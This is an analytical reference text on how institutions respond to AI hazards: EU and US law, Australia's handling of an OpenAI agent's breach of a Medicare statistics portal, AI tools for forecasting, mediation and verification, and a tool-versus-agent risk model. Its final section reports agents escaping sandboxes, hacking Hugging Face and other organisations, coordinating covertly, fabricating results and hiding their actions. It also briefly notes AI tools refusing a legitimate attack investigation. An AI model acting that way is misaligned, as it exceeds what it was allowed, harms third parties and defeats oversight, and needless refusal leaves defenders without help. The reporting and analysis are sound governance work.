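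In these cases, institutions learned mainly where harm was visible, repeated and survivable. Some AI hazards are like this, such as fraud, faulty medical advice and small intrusions into computer systems. But an engineered pandemic might happen only once, and a tool that slants its advice may cause harm for years without anyone noticing. For hazards like these, governments would have to act on measurements and warnings, as they did for the ozone layer, or on near misses, if the people who know about them report them.

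### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long it can take to decide on rules and enforce them. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. The draft mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models only late in the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for the makers of these models began to apply a year later.

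The Commission could enforce those duties from 2 August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. These powers are strong, but the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

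The unit's parent body, the AI Office, acted quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers began. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

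The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research activities and the companies were testing their systems when the break-ins happened. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. A court might take years to settle the question.

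Gardhouse and colleagues see a deeper problem in the Act's assumptions that an AI system stays roughly the same after its release and that each company involved has a clear role. An agent can combine one company's model with another's software and behave differently in each new setting. The Act also divides enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office, which may delay action when an agent's behaviour involves both.

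The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and member states were behind in setting up their authorities. Systems already in use before those dates will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although stricter rules apply to systems meant for public authorities.

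This delay matters for tool AI in particular because the postponed duties include Article 14, which requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must stay aware of. Europe did not prepare in time for this legal requirement for careful human approval.

The same amending law shows that Europe can move faster. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced sexual images of real people without their consent. Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect* reports that international outrage led the EU to outlaw systems that make such images. The ban applied from 2 December, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It helped that the harm was visible,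 that there were many victims, and that lawmakers could add the ban to a bill they were already discussing. Even if every hazard were addressed within eleven months, twenty new hazards a year would leave about eighteen awaiting a response at any given time.

### State laws in America

In the United States, states have written most of the binding rules for advanced AI. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a general deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

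These laws mainly help governments notice hazards, and how well they do that depends on what counts as an incident. California counts loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into a government website without hurting anyone could meet neither condition.

The penalties are small for the largest companies. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat violation. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million every 26 minutes.

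Illinois has regulated particular uses of AI, and its rule for psychotherapy comes close to a legal definition of tool AI. Since August 2025, AI may not make therapeutic decisions on its own there, and a licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it produces. Under a second law, in force since January 2026, employers must tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring or dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. Rules like these are easier to enforce than a general ban on agents, because a state already licenses therapists and hears complaints from workers, but they don't help with an AI system that a company is still testing.

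State AI laws may not last either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Congress could also replace them with a single national law, which might be stronger or weaker.

### The breach of an Australian government portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, a government agency, that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. Someone had asked the agent to research medical spending. This was a request for information, the kind people would make of a tool, but the agent could also act. It broke into the website after failing to get non-public data from another agency.

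Documents tabled in parliament allow an unusually exact account of the response. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the last, which is the date of the government's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach internally by this date | 54 |
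| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute have heard | 92 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations | 144 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days that passed before the prime minister's office knew about the breach, and almost a month of that delay came after the company's security team had documented it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said it had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on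 breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him apologising to Australians.

The government then lost time of its own because OpenAI had written to an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked only once a day, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports. The Australian National Audit Office had warned about the agency's readiness in 2024, when it found Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Services Australia accepted all ten of the audit's recommendations.

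The most worrying part is that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it, as Kwon agreed. OpenAI found it only by searching billions of past agent runs, a review it began after its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face had become public. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving misaligned agents.

Enforcement has been weak so far. Australian police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government now plans an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. It is also considering a new offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent their models from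 causing harm.

Much of this is still a plan. The government expects to introduce its bill in 2027, and the review said the government should "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out. The head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the skilled people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. If the bill passes on schedule, Australia will have a binding rule about a year or more after the breach, which is quick compared with the AI Act.

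The direct harm was minor. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Australia therefore got a warning without serious harm and has begun to correct its mistakes, but a malicious group using the same method would not have sent a warning email.

### Slow adoption or compressed change

Whether a response time of a year or more is good enough depends on how fast AI changes the world. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that institutions will have time to respond. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products, which depends on how fast people and organisations can change. For example, American factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings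 and retrain workers. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, and most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals and banks have to follow rules and protect their reputations.

They expect people to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising it. Since nobody can predict which harms will occur, they recommend resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover from it. They oppose trying to confine powerful AI to a few trusted developers because they think such limits would be hard to enforce, concentrate power, and leave society dependent on a few companies' safeguards.

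William MacAskill, who helped propose the long reflection, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that institutions may have far less time. Once AI systems can do the work of human researchers, developers can run enormous numbers of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's research capacity was growing roughly 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. They think this could produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

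Institutions would not speed up to match. At ten times the pace, the events of the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours. The five years and three months between the proposal of the AI Act and its enforcement powers would contain as much change as half a century did before. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that physical experiments and construction will slow some fields, but they expect many new hazards to arrive close together and conclude that some preparation can't wait.

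The two sides agree more than they seem to. Resilience would be useful at either speed, and Bengio and colleagues made it one of their four main research areas because there are gaps in efforts to prevent harm. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that companies lack strong enough incentives to use them. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary measures can do a lot.

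The disagreement is sharpest over hazards that don't depend on adoption. A hospital's caution slows the spread of AI in medicine, but it doesn't slow an attacker or a company using its newest model internally. The model that broke into the Australian portal was unreleased, so slow adoption gave Australia no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers also face practical obstacles and that defenders can use similar tools. The Australian case fits that reply because the damage was small and the flaw was repairable. The reply is weaker for an attack that could kill millions before defenders could respond.

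Future evidence could favour either view.

| What to watch | Favours normal technology | Favours compressed change |
|---|---|---|
| What firms let AI do without approval | Lags years behind what AI can do | Catches up within months, even in hospitals and banks |
| Scientific progress outside software | Trials and construction still set the pace | Several fields make decades of progress in a few years |
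| New kinds of hazard | About as many each year, though incidents multiply | Many more each year |
| The worst incidents | Known methods contain the damage | The damage exceeds anything governments had planned for |

Progress on software tasks looks fast so far. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, cites the research organisation METR's measurements of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The length rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in under two years. The office warns that these results don't imply that models can work as independently in real jobs, so they count as evidence for compressed change only if the measures in the other rows of the table start to change too.

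In two of the office's five scenarios, AI has similar abilities and matches most people at most intellectual tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work, and international standards keep systems mostly secure. In the other, AI displaces people from most tasks. Ability alone therefore doesn't determine whether people keep making the decisions. The office doesn't estimate which scenario is more likely.

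Waiting for clear evidence is riskier if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right. Suppose the number of new hazards per year doubles annually, and a government starts a three-year reform when it reaches eight. By the time the reform is finished, 64 new hazards are arriving each year. But acting early on a mistaken forecast has drawbacks too, especially if it gives a few companies or officials control they later refuse to give up. Governments can avoid most of that danger by starting with measures that are easy to reverse and useful whether hazards multiply quickly or slowly, such as short deadlines for reporting incidents and enough trained staff to read the reports.

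## Using AI tools to strengthen institutions

Governments could also respond faster by using the new tools themselves. A service that can design a virus can help a ministry prepare for an outbreak, and one that can break into a website can find the flaw so that its owner can fix it. If institutions use the tools this way, the objection that tool AI depends too much on people is somewhat weaker, because the tools would make those people more competent.

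*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, proposes that people speed up particular uses of AI instead of waiting for companies to build them. Some of these uses would help people see problems coming or reach agreements. Others, such as software that screens DNA orders, would each reduce one specific danger. Companies build obviously profitable products soon after they become possible, so outside effort might bring one forward by only a few weeks or months. Forethought thinks effort could bring neglected products forward by many months or even years.

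People could collect training data, write tests for developers to aim at, persuade AI companies to set aside computing power, and prepare institutions to adopt the resulting tools. One group can usually start this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology more often requires consensus. Forethought suggests that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should already focus on this work.

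Using AI tools to strengthen institutions works only if the institutions' response times fall at least as fast as hazards speed up. Institutions must also adopt the helpful uses before attackers can use the tools to cause harm.

### Forecasting

A forecasting system needs a precise question, such as whether more than 5,000 people will be in hospital with the virus on 1 March. A program then prompts one or more language models to break the question into parts, search for news and data, work out how often similar things have happened, and estimate a probability. The program combines several estimates into one and returns it with reasons and sources.

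Scott Alexander tried one of these systems for his Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He asked how likely it was that the American rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. The system gave an answer of 7% with 212 sources, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can check these answers until 2040. A team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged him tens of thousands of dollars.

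Tournaments test such systems on questions that resolve sooner. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best AI systems with a team of professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team scored −20.03 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. The scale is logarithmic, so the score means roughly that the AI team gave the actual outcomes 18% less probability than the professionals did.

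Between January and April 2026, 173 AI systems answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. Ten professionals answered 99 of them, and the AI systems couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose a team of AI systems based on their results on the other questions. This time the team scored −1.25 against the professionals, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so chance could explain the difference. But nine of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

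AI systems have also started to win forecasting contests. An AI system came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with about fifty questions. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer cup, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Luck matters a lot with so few questions, but the trend is consistent with the larger comparison.

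A separate claim, that AI systems now forecast as well as superforecasters, is weaker than it sounds. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. The superforecasters last made forecasts for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and that teams forecast better. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check its other objection, which is that the test shows AI systems the current prediction-market price for some questions. Forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) found in August that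 none of the 527 entrants reliably beat the market price, and the superforecasters' median forecast didn't either.

This matters to the health ministry because a new virus has no market price for an AI system to copy. The ministry also wants to know what would happen if it closed the schools, and conditional questions like this are harder. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on them when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

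Like records of accepted advice, a correct forecast of what will happen if schools close can mislead people about the effect of closing them, because governments tend to close schools when an outbreak is already severe. The institute's researchers are studying this problem with the strategy game Freeciv, in which they can load a saved game, change one decision and play on to see its effect.

Astral Codex Ten notes that top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. A regulator that relied on such forecasts would prepare too late.

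### Helping groups agree

With good forecasts, an institution still has to find out what people want. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Suppose five councillors disagree about closing schools. Each privately writes an opinion. One language model drafts group statements, and another predicts how strongly each councillor would endorse each draft. The councillors rank the best drafts and criticise the winner, and the first model revises it in response to their criticisms. The councillors never talk to one another directly, which *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes as a limitation of the method.

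*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a study of 5,734 participants in Britain, in which about 56% preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator. The successful statements included dissenting views as well as the majority's, and groups tended to move closer to agreement. The human mediators were other participants, not professionals, so the result shows a modest lead over amateurs. But the system could mediate for thousands of groups at once.

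The mediator searches for whatever statement people will accept, which is almost the opposite of Drexler's conditional score for advisers. That is reasonable if a group only needs a decision its members will accept, but less useful when the question has a correct answer. If all five councillors wrongly believe that children can't spread the virus, a statement that repeats the mistake will score well, and so will a vague one such as "we should protect children while limiting disruption".

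Another criticism, made by Volpe and summarised in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, is that Habermas himself did not say people should steer deliberation towards consensus. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 study, partly answers this by defining common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. A mediator could also report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give the group an agenda for its next meeting.

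Participants may now be the bottleneck. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that however fast the mediator works, they still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It explores letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but people would miss the discussion that might have changed their minds.

Negotiators have more reason than study participants to hide what they want. Suppose one country would accept a limit on AI training if its rival accepted inspections, and the rival would agree, but neither wants to make the first offer. Forethought suggests that AI could process both sides' private information in confidence. Each government would tell the system the least it would accept, and the system would reveal only whether a deal was possible. Either side could still exaggerate its demands to get better terms, and if both did, they could miss a deal that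 both would have accepted.

### Verifying agreements without exposing secrets

Each country then needs to know that the other is keeping its promise. Suppose they agree not to train any AI model above a certain size. To prove that it is complying, each might have to open its data centres to foreign inspectors, who could learn about its military projects and best methods. Forethought suggests using AI systems as arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak. Experts from both countries would examine the AI inspector's code, install the inspector on a sealed computer and give it the records from the chips. It would report only whether the country had kept to the limit, and technicians would then erase what it had read.

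The principle is older than modern AI. From 1996 to 2002, American, Russian and international experts worked on equipment to check plutonium from nuclear weapons without revealing the weapons' design. It measured the contents of a closed container but showed inspectors only a green or red light. Although the experts solved much of the technical problem, the governments never put the equipment into regular use.

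AI could make inspections much more frequent. If an AI inspector checked every week instead of every month, with the same 20% chance of finding a hidden agent each time, its chance of finding the agent within three months would rise from 49% to almost 95%. But this assumes that each check's chance of success is independent of the others. If a country runs the agent in a data centre it never declared, an inspector that reads only declared records will miss it every week.

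Even yes-or-no answers can give away secrets. Each reveals at most one bit of information, but twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility among a million, so the treaty should fix the questions in advance. The treaty also has to deal with the risk that the inspector's makers have given it a hidden loyalty. Each country could supply its own inspector and call in human experts when the inspectors disagree, but a hostile country could then raise false alarms whenever it liked.

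The same method could protect people's privacy. An AI system could look for attempts to build weapons with a company's services and report only those, so that no employee had to read everyone's conversations. Somebody would still have to decide what the system reports, and a government could quietly add political dissent to the list.

### Building defences before they are needed

Drexler argues that good preparation could protect the world even from superintelligent agents that don't share human values. On his view, the danger comes from the gap between the attacker's abilities and the defenders', which defenders can close before the attacker exists. He starts from Bostrom's definition of a "superpower" as an ability that substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An agent that is a brilliant hacker by today's standards would have no such superpower if equally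 capable services had already spent years securing the world's computers.

Drexler would begin with a contest in which some AI services design attacks and others design defences. Where the facts are uncertain, the simulations should favour the attacker, and planners should compensate by giving the defence far more resources than the attacker. For a pandemic, they might assume a virus that spreads faster than any known one, then add sensors and vaccine factories until the defence contains it by a wide margin. Governments would build these defences before anyone needed them.

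After that, they would monitor what untrusted groups could physically do. This is easier than guessing what those groups want, because a group without laboratory equipment can't make a virus whatever its intentions. Security services would also have to stop threats in time, though Drexler hopes good design would let them use milder measures. Some of these defences would act without human approval, such as software that blocks a DNA order, but each would have a bounded task.

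Some defences can already offer very strong guarantees. Drexler cites seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers have mathematically proved important security properties. An attacker can't get around such a proof by being cleverer. However, the proof covers only the properties the developers described, so it doesn't help if an official gives the attacker a password.

Searching for possible attacks is itself dangerous because it would produce a detailed list of the best ways to cause a catastrophe. Someone who stole the list before the defences were ready could use it to attack. Planners would have to guard the list as carefully as any weapon and release only the defensive designs.

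Drexler calls this preparation "unopposed" because the dangerous agents don't exist yet, but people may still oppose it. A country that builds a nearly perfect shield can attack without fearing retaliation, so its rivals may treat the shield as a threat. Drexler recognises this security dilemma and wants the services to be impartial and genuinely defensive. He sets aside how governments with different interests would agree to them, and says his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. Verification could help if inspectors could confirm that a system was purely defensive, but someone would still control the surveillance.

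### Arrival and adoption

Forethought's argument depends on timing because the same progress in AI makes both attacks and defences possible. Even a short delay can matter when AI abilities grow quickly. Suppose a new kind of model lets attackers design dangerous viruses and hospitals detect them early. Attackers start using it after one month, but hospitals take eighteen months to buy the detection system and train their staff. In the table, the chance of a catastrophe is 2% in each month that the attackers are ahead.

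| | Defence ready | Time to adopt it | Months exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special effort | With the attack | 18 months | 17 | 29% |
| Earlier development | 6 months earlier | 18 months | 11 | 20% |
| Faster adoption | With the attack | 4 months | 3 | 6% |
| Both | 6 months earlier | 4 months | 0 | 0% |

In this example, faster adoption helps more than faster development, because most of the delay is in the hospitals. Forethought accepts that the main obstacle may have nothing to do with AI. It recommends making tools easier to use, building trusted brands and preparing important institutions to adopt them quickly.

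The pressure to adopt AI tools is strongest where money is at stake. One forecasting company's founder says its quickest buyers are usually hedge funds, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. Mantic, another forecasting company, has worked for the British government. But a hedge fund can trade on a better forecast the same day, while a ministry may need a budget, a tender and a legal review before it can commission one. A weak institution may also buy from whichever company has the best salespeople.

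Institutions may also use the tools against one another. A navy could use a forecasting system to find out which neighbouring country is least likely to fight back. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small groups take and keep power. It is especially wary of tools that make promises binding, since they can make threats binding too. If a government could prove that it would attack unless its rival gave up an island, and that nobody could call off the attack, the rival would have a strong reason to give in. Each side would then want to be the first to make such a threat.

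Even if institutions avoid these problems and the tools halve their response times, the backlog will grow if hazards arrive ten times as fast. If new hazards rise from two a year to twenty while the response time falls from three years to a year and a half, the number waiting for a response grows from six to thirty. Broad defences can shrink this backlog by making some hazards harmless without a new decision. If they did so for three-quarters of new hazards, only five a year would need a decision, and seven or eight would be waiting. Fast decisions and broad defences therefore work much better together than either does alone.

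### Choosing a tool without the skill to judge it

An institution that can't judge advice will also find it hard to judge a tool meant to improve its judgement. Suppose three companies offer the health ministry a forecasting system, and each explains convincingly why its own is best. To choose well, the officials would need some of the judgement that the system is supposed to provide.

They can partly avoid the problem by checking each system's forecasts against what happened. The ministry can see whether the hospitals filled up when a system predicted they would, even if it doesn't understand how the system works. At the $8 per forecast that Alexander paid, 200 forecasts from each company would cost $4,800 in total. Developers can also test a system on past events, as Hindustan Times describes, by giving it only the information available at the time. This works only if the system didn't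 learn the outcomes in training.

Such a test takes many questions. Even with 99, Metaculus couldn't tell whether its AI team was worse than the professionals. Halving the uncertainty would take about four times as many. The ministry can collect enough results on weekly hospital admissions, but not on pandemics. A good record on weekly admissions is only weak evidence about a ten-year plan.

People may also reject a forecast from a system with a good record. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and they gave it chances of 1% and 2.2%. In Astral Codex Ten, he admits that he dismissed the answers because they challenged his views, and he decided that such systems don't handle this kind of question well. He may be right, but a minister could say the same about any forecast she disliked. Telling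 the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, suggests that using accurate forecasts may be harder than producing them.

The ministry could reduce this temptation by deciding in advance which questions it will trust a system to answer and what it will do at each probability. For example, it could promise to open extra wards whenever the forecast chance of overcrowding passes 30%. Publishing the forecasts would make them harder to ignore. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) already presents forecasts and reasoning from three AI companies beside those of human experts, so readers can compare them as events unfold.

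Small gains could then build on each other. Better forecasts of hospital admissions would show the ministry which of its departments are usually wrong. It could use the most accurate system to predict which suppliers will deliver late, and spend the money it saves on people who can test more ambitious tools. At each step, officials would only have to notice that a tool had done better than the previous one on something they could measure, rather than recognise superhuman wisdom all at once.

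How much AI tools help institutions depends on how quickly hazards multiply. If the tools cut response times by 10% a year, response times would halve in just under seven years. That would keep up with hazards that grow by 10% a year, and it might be enough if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If hazards doubled every year instead, a three-year response time would have to fall to about five weeks within five years. Few legislatures could decide that fast, however good their advice was, so the defences would have to be in place already.

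## Comparison with routes that rely on AI agents

Every route needs something that may be hard to get, such as a large technical lead or a treaty that all the major powers obey. This includes routes that let AI agents respond for people, which may seem safer if people can't respond in time even with good tools. Dai rated his success stories on several of these requirements and on how much they rely on human safety. The table uses his criteria to compare five routes. The last is Scientist AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system without goals that would check what AI agents do.

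Ratings with an asterisk are this reference's own judgement. They include all the ratings for comprehensive AI services, which Dai left blank. The other ratings come from Dai's interim, corrigible and sovereign stories.

| Route | Difficulty of the AI safety problem | Reliance on human safety | Capability lead needed | Tolerates lower performance | Needs global coordination | Needs controlled access |
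|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI or CAIS, lasting | Medium* | High* | None* | Some* | Yes* | For dangerous services* |
| Tool AI, interim | Low | Medium | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corrigible agents | High | High | None | No | No | No |
| Sovereign | Very high | Low | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI checking agents | High* | High* | None over rivals, but it must match the agents* | Some* | Some* | Yes* |

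Precautions usually make AI slower or more expensive, so each route needs some protection from rivals who skip them. The sovereign's builders are far enough ahead to be careful. In the interim story, governments hold the rivals back. Corrigible agents have neither advantage, so their precautions must add almost no delay or expense.

### The entries Dai left blank

Making comprehensive AI services safe is a problem of medium difficulty. Developers don't have to write down what humanity values, but they must prevent services that plan from acquiring aims and connected services from drifting. Dai gave the same difficulty rating to the pivotal tool, which also has to be very powerful and then stop. Comprehensive AI services rely heavily on human safety because people make every large decision for as long as the arrangement lasts.

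Many firms supply the services, so no single project needs a lead over its rivals, but society's defences do need to be ahead of anyone who builds a dangerous agent.

The entry for how much lower performance the route can tolerate is "some", because the answer depends on who is competing. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre points out that people have barely explored what existing systems can do, and that some of the most capable ones, such as those that recognise speech or play games, are narrow. A hospital might therefore lose little by using tools instead of agents, but an army whose enemy uses agents could lose a war.

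Drexler might dispute the "yes" for global coordination, because he expects little demand for open-ended agents. Shah left the question open for his own similar plan. He could imagine limited AI being so competitive that nobody would have to hold back, or dangerous AI being so easy to build that only strong coordination would work. But any arrangement would have to last for decades, and one powerful exception could end it.

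Access to a service needs control only where the service could help someone cause a catastrophe. Tighter control than that can hurt defenders. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that when Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems in July 2026, commercial AI tools refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigation from an attack. Its staff turned to an open-weight model, which reviewed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions.

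Dai's rating of "medium" for reliance in the interim row assumes that the AIs are limited. If governments used superhuman services during the interim, they would depend on human judgement as much as in the first row, though for a shorter time.

### How agents depend on people

A corrigible agent passes on its user's faults. If the health minister tells it to keep bad news about the epidemic out of the papers until after the election, it will do this more skilfully than her press office could, and there will be no press officer to object. A corrigible agent accepts correction and shutdown, but somebody has to notice when it needs them. If it makes 500 choices a day and an official has time to review 20, she sees 4% of them.

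One reader of Dai's post suggested rating this route's reliance "medium" instead of "high" if the agent acts on what its users would want after reflection. That would help with careless orders. But the agent would then have to decide when the minister's order differs from what she would want after reflection, and the more often it overruled her, the weaker her power to correct it would be.

A sovereign's safety depends on the people who build it and set its values. Dai's description lets them specify those values indirectly, for instance as whatever people would want if they thought carefully. The builders would still have to choose whose wishes count, whether to include animals or future generations, and what happens when people continue to disagree. A few hundred engineers might settle these questions for everyone. Unlike a bad minister, a sovereign with bad values might never leave power.

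Dai also rated the sovereign as needing no global coordination, since it would take control before rivals could compete. That assumes other governments either don't find out or can't stop the project. A government that learned a foreign laboratory was about to launch such a system might well bomb the laboratory.

### The break-even condition

Tools are safer than agents when the misalignment risk they remove is larger than the human risk they add. Let *m* again be the misalignment risk and *h* the three human risks combined, with the subscripts A for agents and T for tools. If the failures are independent, tools are safer when

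(1 − *m*ₜ)(1 − *h*ₜ) > (1 − *m*ₐ)(1 − *h*ₐ).

For small risks, this is roughly *m*ₐ − *m*ₜ > *h*ₜ − *h*ₐ. In the earlier example, misalignment risk was 10% with agents and 1% with tools, and human risk was about 8% in both cases, so the human risk under tools could double to about 16% before agents became safer.

For the pandemic plan, a tool is probably safer than an agent. Suppose an agent running the whole response has a 5% chance of causing a disaster through misalignment, against 1% for a planning tool. Officials make more decisions with the tool, so suppose the chance of a disastrous human failure rises from 4% to 6%. The increase is small because the ministry has days to think. If the two risks are independent, the total is 8.8% with the agent and 6.9% with the tool.

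By contrast, an agent could be much safer than a tool for defending a hospital network. An automated attack might spread through the network in ten minutes, while the engineer on call takes forty to read a warning and approve a response. Suppose the misalignment risk is 2% for a defensive agent and 0.5% for a tool that only recommends actions. Suppose also that the chance of human failure is 3% with the agent and 15% with the tool, mostly because approval comes too late. The total risk is then 4.9% with the agent and 15.4% with the tool.

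In these cases, all disasters count as equally bad. If a misalignment failure in the hospital did ten times as much damage as a late response, the expected damage would be about 0.23 units with the agent and 0.20 with the tool, so the tool would be slightly better. If the agent were confined to one network and could only disconnect machines, its failures might do little enough damage that it would remain the better choice. A country can therefore use tools for its pandemic plans and narrow agents for network defence, in line with Drexler's distinction between strategic and tactical tasks.

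All these numbers are invented, and the result is most sensitive to *m*ₐ, the misalignment risk with agents. Until 2026, the evidence on that risk came mostly from laboratory experiments.

### The agent incidents of 2026

The most serious incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well new models could hack. The company ran them in sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to isolate a program. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's staff hadn't told them to do this and didn't know about it for several days. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised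 message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The Australian breach was only one of the cases OpenAI found when it later searched its records. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) lists the findings, including agents that got around access controls, used exposed passwords and inserted commands into other organisations' systems. Some agents also posted on outside websites, which OpenAI calls "agent spam".

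Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* mentions smaller cases at Anthropic and Meta. In May, before any of these incidents became public, METR published a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

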